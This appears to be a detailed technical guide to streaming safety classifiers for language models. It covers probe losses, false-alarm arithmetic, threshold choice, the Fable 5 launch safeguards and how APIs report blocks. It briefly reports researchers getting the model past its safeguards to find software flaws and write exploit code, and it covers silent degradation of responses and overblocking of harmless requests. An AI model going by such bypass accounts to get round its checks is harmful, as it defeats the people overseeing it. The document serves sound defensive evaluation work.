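Two responses might begin with the same 100 tokens about the history of a chemical. Response A then explains how to make a weapon from the chemical, so its label is 1 (harmful). Response B then describes safety regulations, so its label is 0.

Standard training uses cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the probability that the probe gives. Over the shared opening, the activations are identical, so the probe has to give the same p for both responses. The combined penalty is:

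−ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.39. If the probe correctly gave the harmless opening p = 0.01, the penalty would be 4.62. Plain cross-entropy therefore trains the probe to give a harmless opening a 50% chance of being harmful. During streaming, such a score could stop both responses before they diverge.

Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position a weight that grows with its logit:

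Loss = Σ w_t × CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy penalty, y is the label of the exchange, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest logits.

If the probe gives response A a logit of −4 on each of the first 100 tokens and +4 on each of the next 100, it classifies every token correctly. A plain average of the penalties would still be about 2.0, because every opening token counts as a mistake. The new weights make an opening token count about one three-thousandth (e^(−8)) as much as a harmful one, so the loss drops to 0.02 and the probe is barely penalized for calling the opening harmless.

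The weights also penalize false alarms heavily. Suppose a 200-token version of response B has a logit of −4 everywhere except one position, where it is +4. A plain average gives a loss of only 0.04, since 199 positions are right. Under the new weights, the single wrong position gets 94% of the weight, and the loss is 3.8. This suits a streaming check, because one flag is enough to end a response.

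#### What the changes achieved

Cunningham and colleagues retrained the probe with one or both changes removed and ran it on recorded jailbreak attempts, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The most attacks succeeded against the probe with neither averaging nor weighting. Either change alone helped, and the two together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. The loss from Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which used the highest score so far, also did worse.

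The test counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. If an operator shows users text as it is generated, a late flag comes after they have already seen most of the harmful answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, change the labels instead of the weights. On the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful response has a target score of 1. On later passes, the target at token t becomes:

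q_t = β + (1 − β) × c_t

Here c_t is the share of the total rise in the detector's score that had occurred by token t on the previous pass, and β shrinks as training continues. If β is 0.2 and only 5% of the rise came during the harmless opening, the target at the end of that opening is 0.24 instead of 1. Wei and colleagues report that the method matches or beats earlier streaming detectors. Because the targets are computed from the detector's own scores, an error about where the harm begins can carry over to the next pass.

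The strongest reason to use a probe for streaming is that it needs little computation. It uses only about one twenty-thousandth as much as a small separate model, so an operator can practically run it on every token.

### Longer responses, more false alarms

Each extra check gives a harmless response another chance to trigger a false flag. If a check wrongly flags harmless text with probability f, and the checks are independent, a response that goes through n checks has this chance of being stopped by mistake:

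1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For small values, this is close to n × f. The table assumes f is 0.01% and the classifier runs every 64 tokens.

| Response length | Checks | Responses wrongly stopped | Wrong stops per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 2 | 0.02% | 20 |
| 512 tokens | 8 | 0.08% | 80 |
| 1,024 tokens | 16 | 0.16% | 160 |
| 4,096 tokens | 64 | 0.64% | 640 |
| 64,000 tokens | 1,000 | 9.5% | 9,500 |

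A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.01% per check, but a customer who generates very long documents could still lose almost one in ten of them to false positives, because each document is checked many times.

The checks aren't independent, because each one covers much of the same text as the one before. A chemistry lesson that looks suspicious at token 640 will probably still look suspicious at token 704. If every check on a response had the same result, the chance of a wrong stop would stay at 0.01% however long the response was. The chance for 4,096 tokens is therefore between 0.01% and 0.64%, as long as f is the same at every check. If false flags tended to come in runs of eight, the chance would be about 0.08%.

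The Streaming Content Monitor study suggests that a classifier's errors on repeated checks of the same response are strongly correlated. The largest ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of complete harmless responses. In the fragment test, it ran after every token of these responses, which averaged about 216 words, or nearly 300 tokens. If errors at that rate were independent, it would have stopped almost every harmless response. It stopped only 36.8%, though that is still more than five times the rate for a single check.

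Correlation between a classifier's errors lowers the total number of wrong stops but concentrates them on fewer users. A chemistry teacher may lose one response after another while most customers never lose any, and an average over all traffic would not show this difference.

Averaging scores over several tokens lowers f itself by removing many isolated spikes. If the probe runs after every token, averaging also makes neighbouring checks more alike, because two consecutive 16-token averages share 15 tokens. With checks 64 tokens apart, these windows don't overlap, so the benefit comes only from the lower f. Averaging does little for a response that looks suspicious for several paragraphs.

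An operator can also check every 256 tokens instead of every 64, which cuts the number of checks by three-quarters. Each batch then takes 5.7 seconds to write, so users either wait longer or see more unchecked text. If the checks are strongly correlated, false alarms fall by much less than three-quarters.

#### Setting the limit and threshold together

The output length limit affects how strict the classifier can be because it caps the number of checks. Suppose the classifier checks a response every 64 tokens, and an operator will accept wrongly stopping at most 0.1% of harmless responses that reach the limit. If the checks are independent, a limit of 512 tokens allows a false positive rate of about 0.0125% per check. A limit of 4,096 tokens allows only about 0.0016%, which requires a higher threshold and lets more harmful text through.

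Raising the limit doesn't affect responses that would have ended before reaching it. Microsoft's researchers found that GPT responses averaged 311 tokens, and a response of that length goes through about five checks whatever the limit. The extra false alarms occur in long responses, where a stop also wastes the most work. To choose a threshold, the operator should therefore run the complete streaming system on harmless responses of realistic length, count a response as a false positive if any check flags it, and report results separately for short and long responses.

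The hardware shop could set a different threshold for each task. If f is 0.01% and the checks are independent, a short answer capped at 512 tokens has at most a 0.08% chance of being wrongly stopped, while an 8,000-token repair guide, with 125 checks, has a 1.2% chance. A higher threshold for the guides would reduce this difference, but the check would then be weakest where an attacker could get the longest response. The shop might do better to keep one threshold and divide each guide into shorter sections.

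## Setting the threshold: false alarms against misses

After choosing a classifier, an operator must set its threshold, the score at which the classifier acts. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more harmful exchanges through. A vendor can therefore quote a low rate for either error by letting the other rise.

The table shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses for a hypothetical classifier whose scores for harmless and harmful text follow two overlapping bell curves. The classifier checks a million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. The threshold falls from the top row to the bottom.

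| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 88.8 | 47% | |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95.0 | 16% | 65 |
| 0.10% | 1,000 | 96.7 | 8.8% | 290 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 98.8 | 2.5% | 1,350 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Blatant cases score high, so the classifier can catch them with few false alarms. The remaining harmful exchanges look more and more like ordinary ones, so catching each additional one produces more false alarms.

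### Weighing the two errors

An operator can derive the threshold from the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should block any exchange with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. An exchange just above that threshold is almost certainly harmless. Low precision can therefore result from a sensible weighing of the two errors, so it doesn't prove that the classifier is bad.

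The table gives the same result. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, an extra catch justifies 65 or 290 more false alarms but not 1,350, so the best of the four settings is a false positive rate of 0.10%. With a finer search, the best rate would be about 0.17%.

The formula needs a true probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Training data contains far more harmful examples than real traffic does. If half the training examples are harmful, the classifier in effect starts from even odds before it reads anything. The operator has to correct for the base rate, the share of real exchanges that are harmful. With a score s and a base rate π, the rule becomes:

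s / (1 − s) > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

With the same costs and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is about 10, which gives a threshold of 0.91. At a chemical supplier where 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the right-hand side is about 1, and the threshold drops to 0.50. Two operators with the same costs and the same classifier can therefore need different thresholds because their base rates differ.

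This correction assumes that the scores are accurate on evenly mixed data. An operator can check this on a balanced test set, where about 80% of the exchanges that score close to 0.8 should be harmful.

The harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate. For the hardware shop, a false alarm might mean a phone call to the help desk, and a missed insult might mean an apology and a refund. Nobody can estimate the harm from a missed request for help with a chemical weapon in the same way. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. A user who gets an answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal, so an operator with such a fallback can set a lower threshold.

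### Calibrating on ordinary traffic

When nobody can estimate the harm from a miss, the operator can fix the rate of flags on ordinary traffic and accept the resulting recall. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic calibrated their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of a million logged ChatGPT conversations.

To flag about 0.1% of ordinary conversations, an operator runs the classifier on a large sample of them, records the highest score in each, sorts the scores and puts the threshold just below the top 0.1%. The operator doesn't need to estimate how harmful each kind of error is or how common attacks are, or to convert scores to probabilities. The method also makes comparisons fairer, because if two classifiers flag the same share of ordinary traffic, the one that catches more attacks is better.

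The sample has to be large. In 10,000 conversations, only ten are above the threshold, so by chance the true flag rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

A fixed flag rate implies a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, even if nobody states it. Among the four settings in the table, an operator should choose 0.10% only if a miss is worse than 290 false alarms but not as bad as 1,350. Working out this range is a useful check on a target that somebody picked because it was a round number.

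A system with two classifiers has two thresholds, and many pairs of settings produce the same total of false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier work, Sharma and colleagues tried a range of threshold pairs for their prompt and response classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, the false positive rate could rise at most 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's. On single-turn WildChat prompts, it could reach 5%. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of needless refusals, it could rise by at most 5 points. Using several limits rules out a system that does well on everyday chat but refuses most harmless questions that sound alarming.

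The rate on the calibration data may not carry over to live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two of their systems to 0.1% on WildChat, which then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. The rate fell in both cases, but it could rise on a service for chemistry teachers. An operator can measure the live rate with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live exchanges but blocks nothing.

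### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful exchanges are rare, a small change in the false positive rate has a large effect on precision. Suppose two classifiers each screen a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and each catches 95 of the harmful ones. They differ only in their false positive rates.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 3,800 |
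| Correct flags | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 16% | 2.4% |

Most flags from either classifier are false alarms, even though both false positive rates look small. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would spend about 20 hours on classifier A's flags and about 130 on classifier B's, and would find 95 true positives either way. An operator that suspended accounts after a single flag would be wrong five times out of six with classifier A and about 40 times out of 41 with classifier B.

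Precision depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, perhaps because attackers had found the service, classifier A would make 9,500 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. Its precision would be 95%, even though the classifier was the same. A precision figure measured on another company's traffic is therefore a poor guide to the precision an operator will get on its own.

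The operator can estimate precision by having people review a sample of flags. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the misses are in the unflagged traffic. Classifier A leaves 5 harmful exchanges among more than 999,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 on average to find one. Operators instead estimate recall from test attacks, which may not resemble the attacks they face. As a result, companies can report more about false alarms than about misses. Users complain about false alarms, and a company can count flags, but a successful misuse may leave no trace that anyone recognises.

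### From exchanges to sessions

A user experiences a whole session, with many exchanges, and one wrong flag may be enough to spoil it. False alarms add up over a session as they do over repeated checks on one response. At 0.05% per exchange, and assuming independence, a session of 20 exchanges has this chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1.0%

If a classifier raises false alarms on 0.38% of exchanges, and the errors are independent, 7.3% of 20-exchange sessions will contain at least one. At a rate of one exchange in 2,000, about one such session in 100 will, so both "one exchange in 2,000" and "one session in 100" can accurately describe the same system.

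As with repeated checks, the chances of a flag are rarely independent, because the exchanges in a session tend to share a subject. The same number of flags is therefore concentrated in fewer sessions, so fewer than 1% of sessions have a flag.

Converting a per-session flag rate back to a per-exchange rate requires knowing how long the sessions are. Again assuming independence, a service that flags 5% of sessions flags about 1% of exchanges if each session has 5 exchanges, 0.26% if it has 20, and 0.05% if it has 100. Coding agents normally have long sessions, so the same per-session rate in a coding product and a chat product may come from very different classifiers.

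### What Anthropic's refusal rates measure

The five refusal rates in Anthropic's two papers don't all measure the same thing, though readers often treat them as a steady improvement from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in 2026.

| Figure | System | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Prompt and response classifiers, 2025 paper | Rise in refusals compared with the unguarded model |
| 0.073% | Prompt and response classifiers, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | Share of production traffic refused |
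| 0.038% | Exchange classifier | Share of production traffic refused |
| 0.036% | Two-stage cascade | Share of production traffic refused |
| 0.050% | Probe with a separate classifier | Share of production traffic flagged |

Sharma and colleagues obtained the 0.38% from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where it amounts to a net increase of 19 refusals. With so few refusals, chance alone could have moved the result to roughly 0.2% or 0.55%. The figure leaves out requests the model would have refused anyway. The classifiers enforced a policy that covered only chemical weapons.

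The four later systems enforced a broader policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% directly with the earlier 0.38%, but the policy, the guarded model and the way of counting had all changed. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the final system cut that by about a third. The final system flagged more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade, but it needed less computation than either and, in Anthropic's tests with paid attackers, had a lower rate of serious weaknesses.

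The source of the 0.050% is slightly unclear. According to the paper's text, it comes from a shadow deployment that ran through December 2025, but according to a chart caption, all four production figures come from the first week after deployment. A week and a month can give different rates, especially if users change their behaviour once blocking begins.

#### Flag rates and false positive rates

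None of the five figures separates wrong flags from right ones, so they are flag rates and not false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues use "flag rate", "refusal rate" and "false positive rate" almost interchangeably. The flag rate combines two quantities:

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate

For any classifier that does better than chance, the flag rate is at least as high as the false positive rate. The two rates are close when harm is rare. For example, with a flag rate of 0.05%, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 95% recall, correct flags make up about 0.01% of traffic and the false positive rate is about 0.04%.

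The flag rate rises further above the false positive rate when attacks increase. If harmful attempts rose to 1 in 1,000 exchanges, the flag rate would nearly triple, to about 0.14%. An operator who mistook this increase for false alarms might raise the threshold during an attack. Reviewing a sample of flags prevents this mistake. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of reviewed flags that were wrong gives a close estimate of the false positive rate.

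### The broad launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the threshold as a "safety margin". The classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could serve attack or defence. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

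The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may shift the effective boundary only a little, so the attacker reaches material inside the margin that was probably harmless anyway. An attacker needs a jailbreak that shifts the boundary past the whole margin to get anything dangerous.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked". One reason was the harm a miss could cause. By Anthropic's own assessment, the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. According to Anthropic, the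 alternative to a broad classifier was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while researchers built a more precise classifier.

The cost rule supports the choice of a lower threshold, because a more capable model makes misses more harmful and a fallback to another strong model makes false alarms less disruptive. These changes don't determine how low the threshold should be.

#### What the classifiers caught

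Even basic questions set off false alarms. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking the new model "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being switched to the older one. The same question soon received a normal answer.

Security professionals had similar complaints. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 handed over routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be recognising cybersecurity as a subject instead of separating harmful work from harmless. That would match Anthropic's description of its biology launch, though Lee's account covers only his own first tests.

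Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK, a security news site, called this a "roughly 5% false-positive rate" and reported seeing far more triggers on legitimate work. Terms such as CVE, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, often set off a fallback.

The two observations are compatible because the 5% counts sessions instead of exchanges, includes correct flags, and averages over everybody who used the model, so it is not a false positive rate. If security work made up 2% of all sessions and all of them fell back, they would add only 2 percentage points to the total. The figure therefore doesn't help a security team predict how often its own sessions will fall back, just as Anthropic's overall rate would not have helped a biology teacher.

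The 5% for Fable 5 can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in Anthropic's paper as a measure of strictness, because the 5% is per session, the 0.05% is per query, and the Fable classifiers covered far more subjects. A regular user could still notice the 5%. If sessions were independent, someone who has ten a week would have up to a 40% chance of at least one fallback each week.

#### The hidden restriction

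On page 13 of the document that accompanied the launch, Anthropic disclosed that it would subtly degrade responses to prompts that appeared to target the development of frontier language models, and that the change "will not be visible to the user". This restriction drew stronger objections than all the visible ones. Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

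Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Some critics argued that it would interfere with academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research. Others argued that silent degradation made any Anthropic release hard to trust. Anthropic reversed the plan the following evening and would now openly send these requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with the other restricted subjects.

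Hiding the fallback from users has a security benefit, because a visible fallback shows an attacker exactly which wording sets off the classifier. But secrecy also hides false alarms. A user who receives a worse answer without being told can't report the error or rephrase the request, and the operator loses the complaints that would reveal a threshold set too low. Users who know that answers can be silently degraded may also suspect it whenever an answer is poor, even if the classifier never flagged them.

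#### A bypass and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

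Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because several less capable models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement included no figure for that increase.

The 99% figure is recall against one known technique, and recall against misuse in general could be much lower. A miss can also have consequences beyond the direct harm. Anthropic considered this bypass minor, but the product was unavailable for nearly three weeks afterward, so the company had good reason to accept extra false alarms to block it.

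### The August and September changes

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Before retraining it, researchers rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and took advice from experts inside and outside the company. Users could expect fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5.

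Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. They still may not ask it to write exploits for those vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, the announcement describes the change as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

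Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* treats these changes as a response to a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. In a separate statement about access to the models, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad and presented their complaints as a sign of the safeguards' strength. That inference is weak, because a broad classifier will generate complaints whether or not it stops determined attackers.

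#### Reading the percentages

Both reductions are real improvements for users, but the published figures leave several things open.

The first is the baseline, which is Fable 5 with its previous safeguards. If those included the stricter July classifier, part of Fable 5.1's 60% reduction only reversed July's increase. For example, if interventions had risen by half in July, a 60% cut would leave them at 60% of the launch level (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6), a 40% reduction since June.

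In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two statements aren't equivalent, because the second group is smaller and is the one the retraining was meant to help.

"False positive" has also had more than one meaning. In August, Anthropic counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which could exclude requests inside the margin, because Anthropic blocks those on purpose. A user whose harmless request is blocked gets the same fallback under either definition, but the difference matters because the same document reports both a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, because of its greater cyber capabilities, and fewer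 false positives than Fable 5's safeguards produced at launch. It also says the new safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Neither announcement gives a miss rate alongside its reduction. For the August retraining, Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. For September, it reports that testing produced no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Outsiders cannot tell from either statement whether recall rose, fell or stayed the same. No later change to the Fable safeguards had surfaced by early October 2026.

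### Three ways to reduce false alarms

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, building a better classifier or narrowing the policy, but users cannot tell which of these changes was made.

Raising the threshold is quick but always risks more misses. With the invented classifier from the start of this section, raising it enough to cut the false positive rate by 85%, from 0.38% to 0.057%, would lower recall from 98.8% to 95.4%. Misses would almost quadruple, from 1.2 to 4.6 in every 100 harmful exchanges.

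A better classifier is the only one of the three options that can reduce false alarms without losing recall, because it separates the two groups of scores more cleanly. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Improved classifiers for the same broad weapons policy reduced that to about 1.74%, and a smaller share of recorded attacks succeeded against them. Better separation may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers had also adjusted the thresholds and expanded the list of permitted content, and the attackers had developed their attempts against the older system.

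An operator can use such an improvement to reduce false alarms at the same recall, catch more attacks at the same false alarm rate, or do some of each. A vendor's announcement of a better classifier therefore doesn't tell customers how their false alarms will change.

Narrowing the policy allows some requests that the operator used to block. The classifier can be just as accurate as before, and its recall can even rise, because the newly permitted requests no longer count as harmful. These requests get through because the operator chose to permit them, not because detection improved. That choice may be right, and Anthropic argues that finding vulnerabilities is the kind of defensive work that makes software safer.

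A narrower policy can account for much of a reported reduction in interventions. Suppose that 40 of every 100 cybersecurity interventions had involved requests to find vulnerabilities. Allowing those requests would remove 40 interventions without any change in the classifier's accuracy. For a 60% reduction overall, the other 60 interventions would only have to fall to 40, a drop of one-third. Anthropic has not published the actual split.

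The August retraining also seems to combine two of the methods. Anthropic describes a classifier that had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and a rewritten policy that set out permitted uses in more detail. The system blocked almost all of biology at launch, so part of the 85% must come from no longer trying to block subjects such as school biology, and part from recognising them more reliably.

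To separate the effects of a better classifier, a narrower policy and a higher threshold, an operator can run the old and new systems on a fixed set of labelled exchanges and score both under the old policy, then under the new one. If recall holds under the old policy while false alarms fall, the classifier has improved. If recall falls under the old policy but holds under the new one, the operator has narrowed the policy. If recall falls under both, the most likely cause is a higher threshold. The operator can confirm this by setting both systems to flag the same share of ordinary traffic and comparing their recall again.

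## Deciding what happens when a response is blocked or cut off

When a classifier flags a response, the operator has to choose what the user sees next. That choice largely determines how much harm a false alarm does. A response cut off at the length limit needs different handling, although it can look the same on the screen.

### Five things to do after a flag

Suppose the hardware shop's classifier flags an answer about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The shop has five options.

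| Action | Cost to the customer | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with an explanation | No answer, but a reason and something to try next | Complaints, and attackers learn what sets off the classifier |
| Stop silently | A broken answer that looks like a fault | Repeated attempts and calls to the help desk |
| Retract text already shown | Text disappears while the customer is reading | Anyone who saved the text keeps it |
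| Answer from a less capable model | A longer wait and perhaps a worse answer | A second model run |
| Deliver it and flag it for human review | None | Reviewers' time, and any harm comes before the review |

An explanation helps most if the customer can act on it. OpenAI suggests that blocked users try a narrower request with only the context it needs, and warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. Users who want to contest repeated blocks should send OpenAI the exact message, the time and the request ID. If an application hides those details, a mistaken block is harder to correct. The shop could also show a staff-written list of dangerous combinations to answer the harmless version of the question.

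Stopping a response without explanation gives attackers the least information, but honest customers will assume a fault and try again. Retracting text that has already been streamed is weak against a user who saves the stream, and the retraction can also come late. When Azure streams text before filtering it, the flag may arrive about 1,000 characters (roughly 250 tokens) after the violation.

A less capable model is a safe fallback only if it can't contribute to the harm in question. It may lack the knowledge to help with a biological weapon but still be as able as a stronger model to insult a customer. The user should also be told about the switch. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company rerouted some flagged requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a fallback. OpenAI first added a notice of the switch to an alpha version of one client and promised it for the others within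 days.

Human review after delivery suits content where a single miss does little damage. It gets expensive when precision is low.

The provider may also act against the account. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests to GPT-5. If the requests continue for long enough, usually seven days, it cuts off their access to the model. The shop can protect itself by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for each customer, to every request. OpenAI can then block one customer, although it currently has no way to unblock an identifier. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious cybersecurity activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

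### How Anthropic handles a blocked request

According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, when a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic returns a normal response with HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and the stop reason "refusal". A second field names the policy category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, or general harms. This field can also be empty. The response includes an explanation too, but its wording can change, so software should display the explanation and not try to interpret it.

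If the block comes before any output, the response has no text. If it comes midway, the response contains the text generated so far, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. Anthropic also warns that the refusals will continue unless the application clears the conversation, or removes or rephrases the turn that caused the block.

#### Falling back to another model

A builder can have the API automatically retry a blocked request on another model, a feature still in beta. By default, Anthropic chooses the fallback model according to the category of the block. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. One is attempts to extract hidden reasoning, where the builder has to change the prompt instead. Builders can also list up to three models themselves, which the API tries in order. Only a classifier's block triggers the fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded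 or has reached its rate limit, the customer gets the original refusal, so a busy service needs spare capacity on both models.

When a block comes midway, the result depends on whether the application streams.

- With streaming, the fallback model receives the partial text and continues from it. The customer sees one answer, begun by one model and finished by another.
- Without streaming, the API drops the partial text, and the fallback model starts afresh.

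Suppose the first model writes 600 tokens before the block and a complete answer takes 1,500. With streaming, the fallback model writes only the remaining 900, while without it the fallback model writes all 1,500 and the shop also pays for 600 that nobody reads. Streaming is cheaper here, but the fallback model has to continue a response that a classifier has just stopped. Earlier tokens influence later ones, so a builder should test whether these answers are as safe as those the fallback model writes from scratch.

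For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again, but it also prolongs the effect of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags the third turn of a 20-turn conversation, and the customer finishes within the hour, the weaker fallback model may write 18 of the 20 responses.

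This routing also complicates monitoring. Anthropic advises builders to count both refusals and responses served by a fallback model, and to raise an alarm if the two counts diverge. In the example, there would be one refusal and 18 fallback responses. With a surplus like that, the builder could miss several refusals in other conversations that no fallback answered. The builder can avoid this by counting the later turns separately. The usage record for those turns has no entry for the model the application requested.

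#### Who pays for a block

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests and not for others.

| When the block comes | Category | Does the customer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | Biology, competing AI models, extracting hidden reasoning | Yes, at normal rates |
| Before any output | Cybersecurity, general harms, or no named category | No |
| Midway | Any | Yes, for the input and the output so far |

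Anthropic says that charging for requests blocked before any output is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It charges only in categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. This restriction limits how often honest customers pay for the classifier's mistakes, and implies that false positives are more common in cybersecurity.

Charging for blocked requests is probably a weak deterrent by itself. If input tokens cost $10 per million, for example, 10,000 blocked attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost an attacker $200. The rate limit may slow a large automated search more than the price does, because blocked requests count against it whether or not Anthropic charges for them.

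A fallback can also add a caching cost. Providers store the work already done on the earlier conversation in a prompt cache, and charge less for reading the cache than for creating it. The fallback model needs its own cache, so the customer would pay to create it twice. Anthropic's fallback credit refunds this extra cost. The automatic fallback applies the credit itself, but a builder who writes the retry by hand has to claim it. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which covers only Claude Fable 5, gives the conditions on Amazon Bedrock. The refusal includes a single-use code, called a token, that expires after five minutes. The retry must repeat the blocked request exactly, or add only the partial response to it. If the claim fails, the builder can retry without the token and pay the full price.

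### Reading the fields of each provider

Each provider marks length cuts and blocks differently.

| API | Length cut | Content block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` | `refusal` |
| OpenAI Responses | Status `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` | Status `incomplete`, reason `content_filter`, or an error such as `cyber_policy` |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | `length` | `content_filter`, or an error |
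| Azure OpenAI | `length` | `content_filter`, or an error |
| Google | `MAX_TOKENS` | `SAFETY`, or a more specific value |

Anthropic uses "refusal" for a classifier's block, but OpenAI uses it for a type of content that holds the model's own explanation of why it declined. A program that uses both providers and treats the two meanings as equivalent will mix classifier blocks with refusals that the model wrote.

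In OpenAI's newer Responses API, the status "incomplete" covers responses that reached the length limit, were blocked for their content, or were interrupted by the application with new input. The program therefore has to read the reason as well as the status.

Blocks can also arrive as errors, sometimes in the middle of a stream. According to Microsoft, Azure either returns an error on the call or reports the content filter as the finish reason, and builders should check for both. Google Cloud's finish-reason reference lists the values in the table, but a block before any output may show up elsewhere in the response, so builders should also test with a prompt that is sure to be blocked.

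A response may be empty because a classifier blocked it before the first token, or because hidden reasoning used up the whole output allowance. Anthropic also describes cases where a model sometimes ends its turn without returning anything after it receives a tool's result, and the stop reason is the one for a normal finish. The application should therefore use the stop reason, not the text, to choose its next step.

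### A decision table for the application

| What happened | Can the application use the text? | Next step | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | Yes | Deliver it, and check whether the model itself declined | Counting the model's own refusal as an answer |
| Cut at the limit | In a chat, with a notice that it is incomplete; as data or code, no | Ask the model to continue, or run the request again with a higher limit | Switching to a weaker model |
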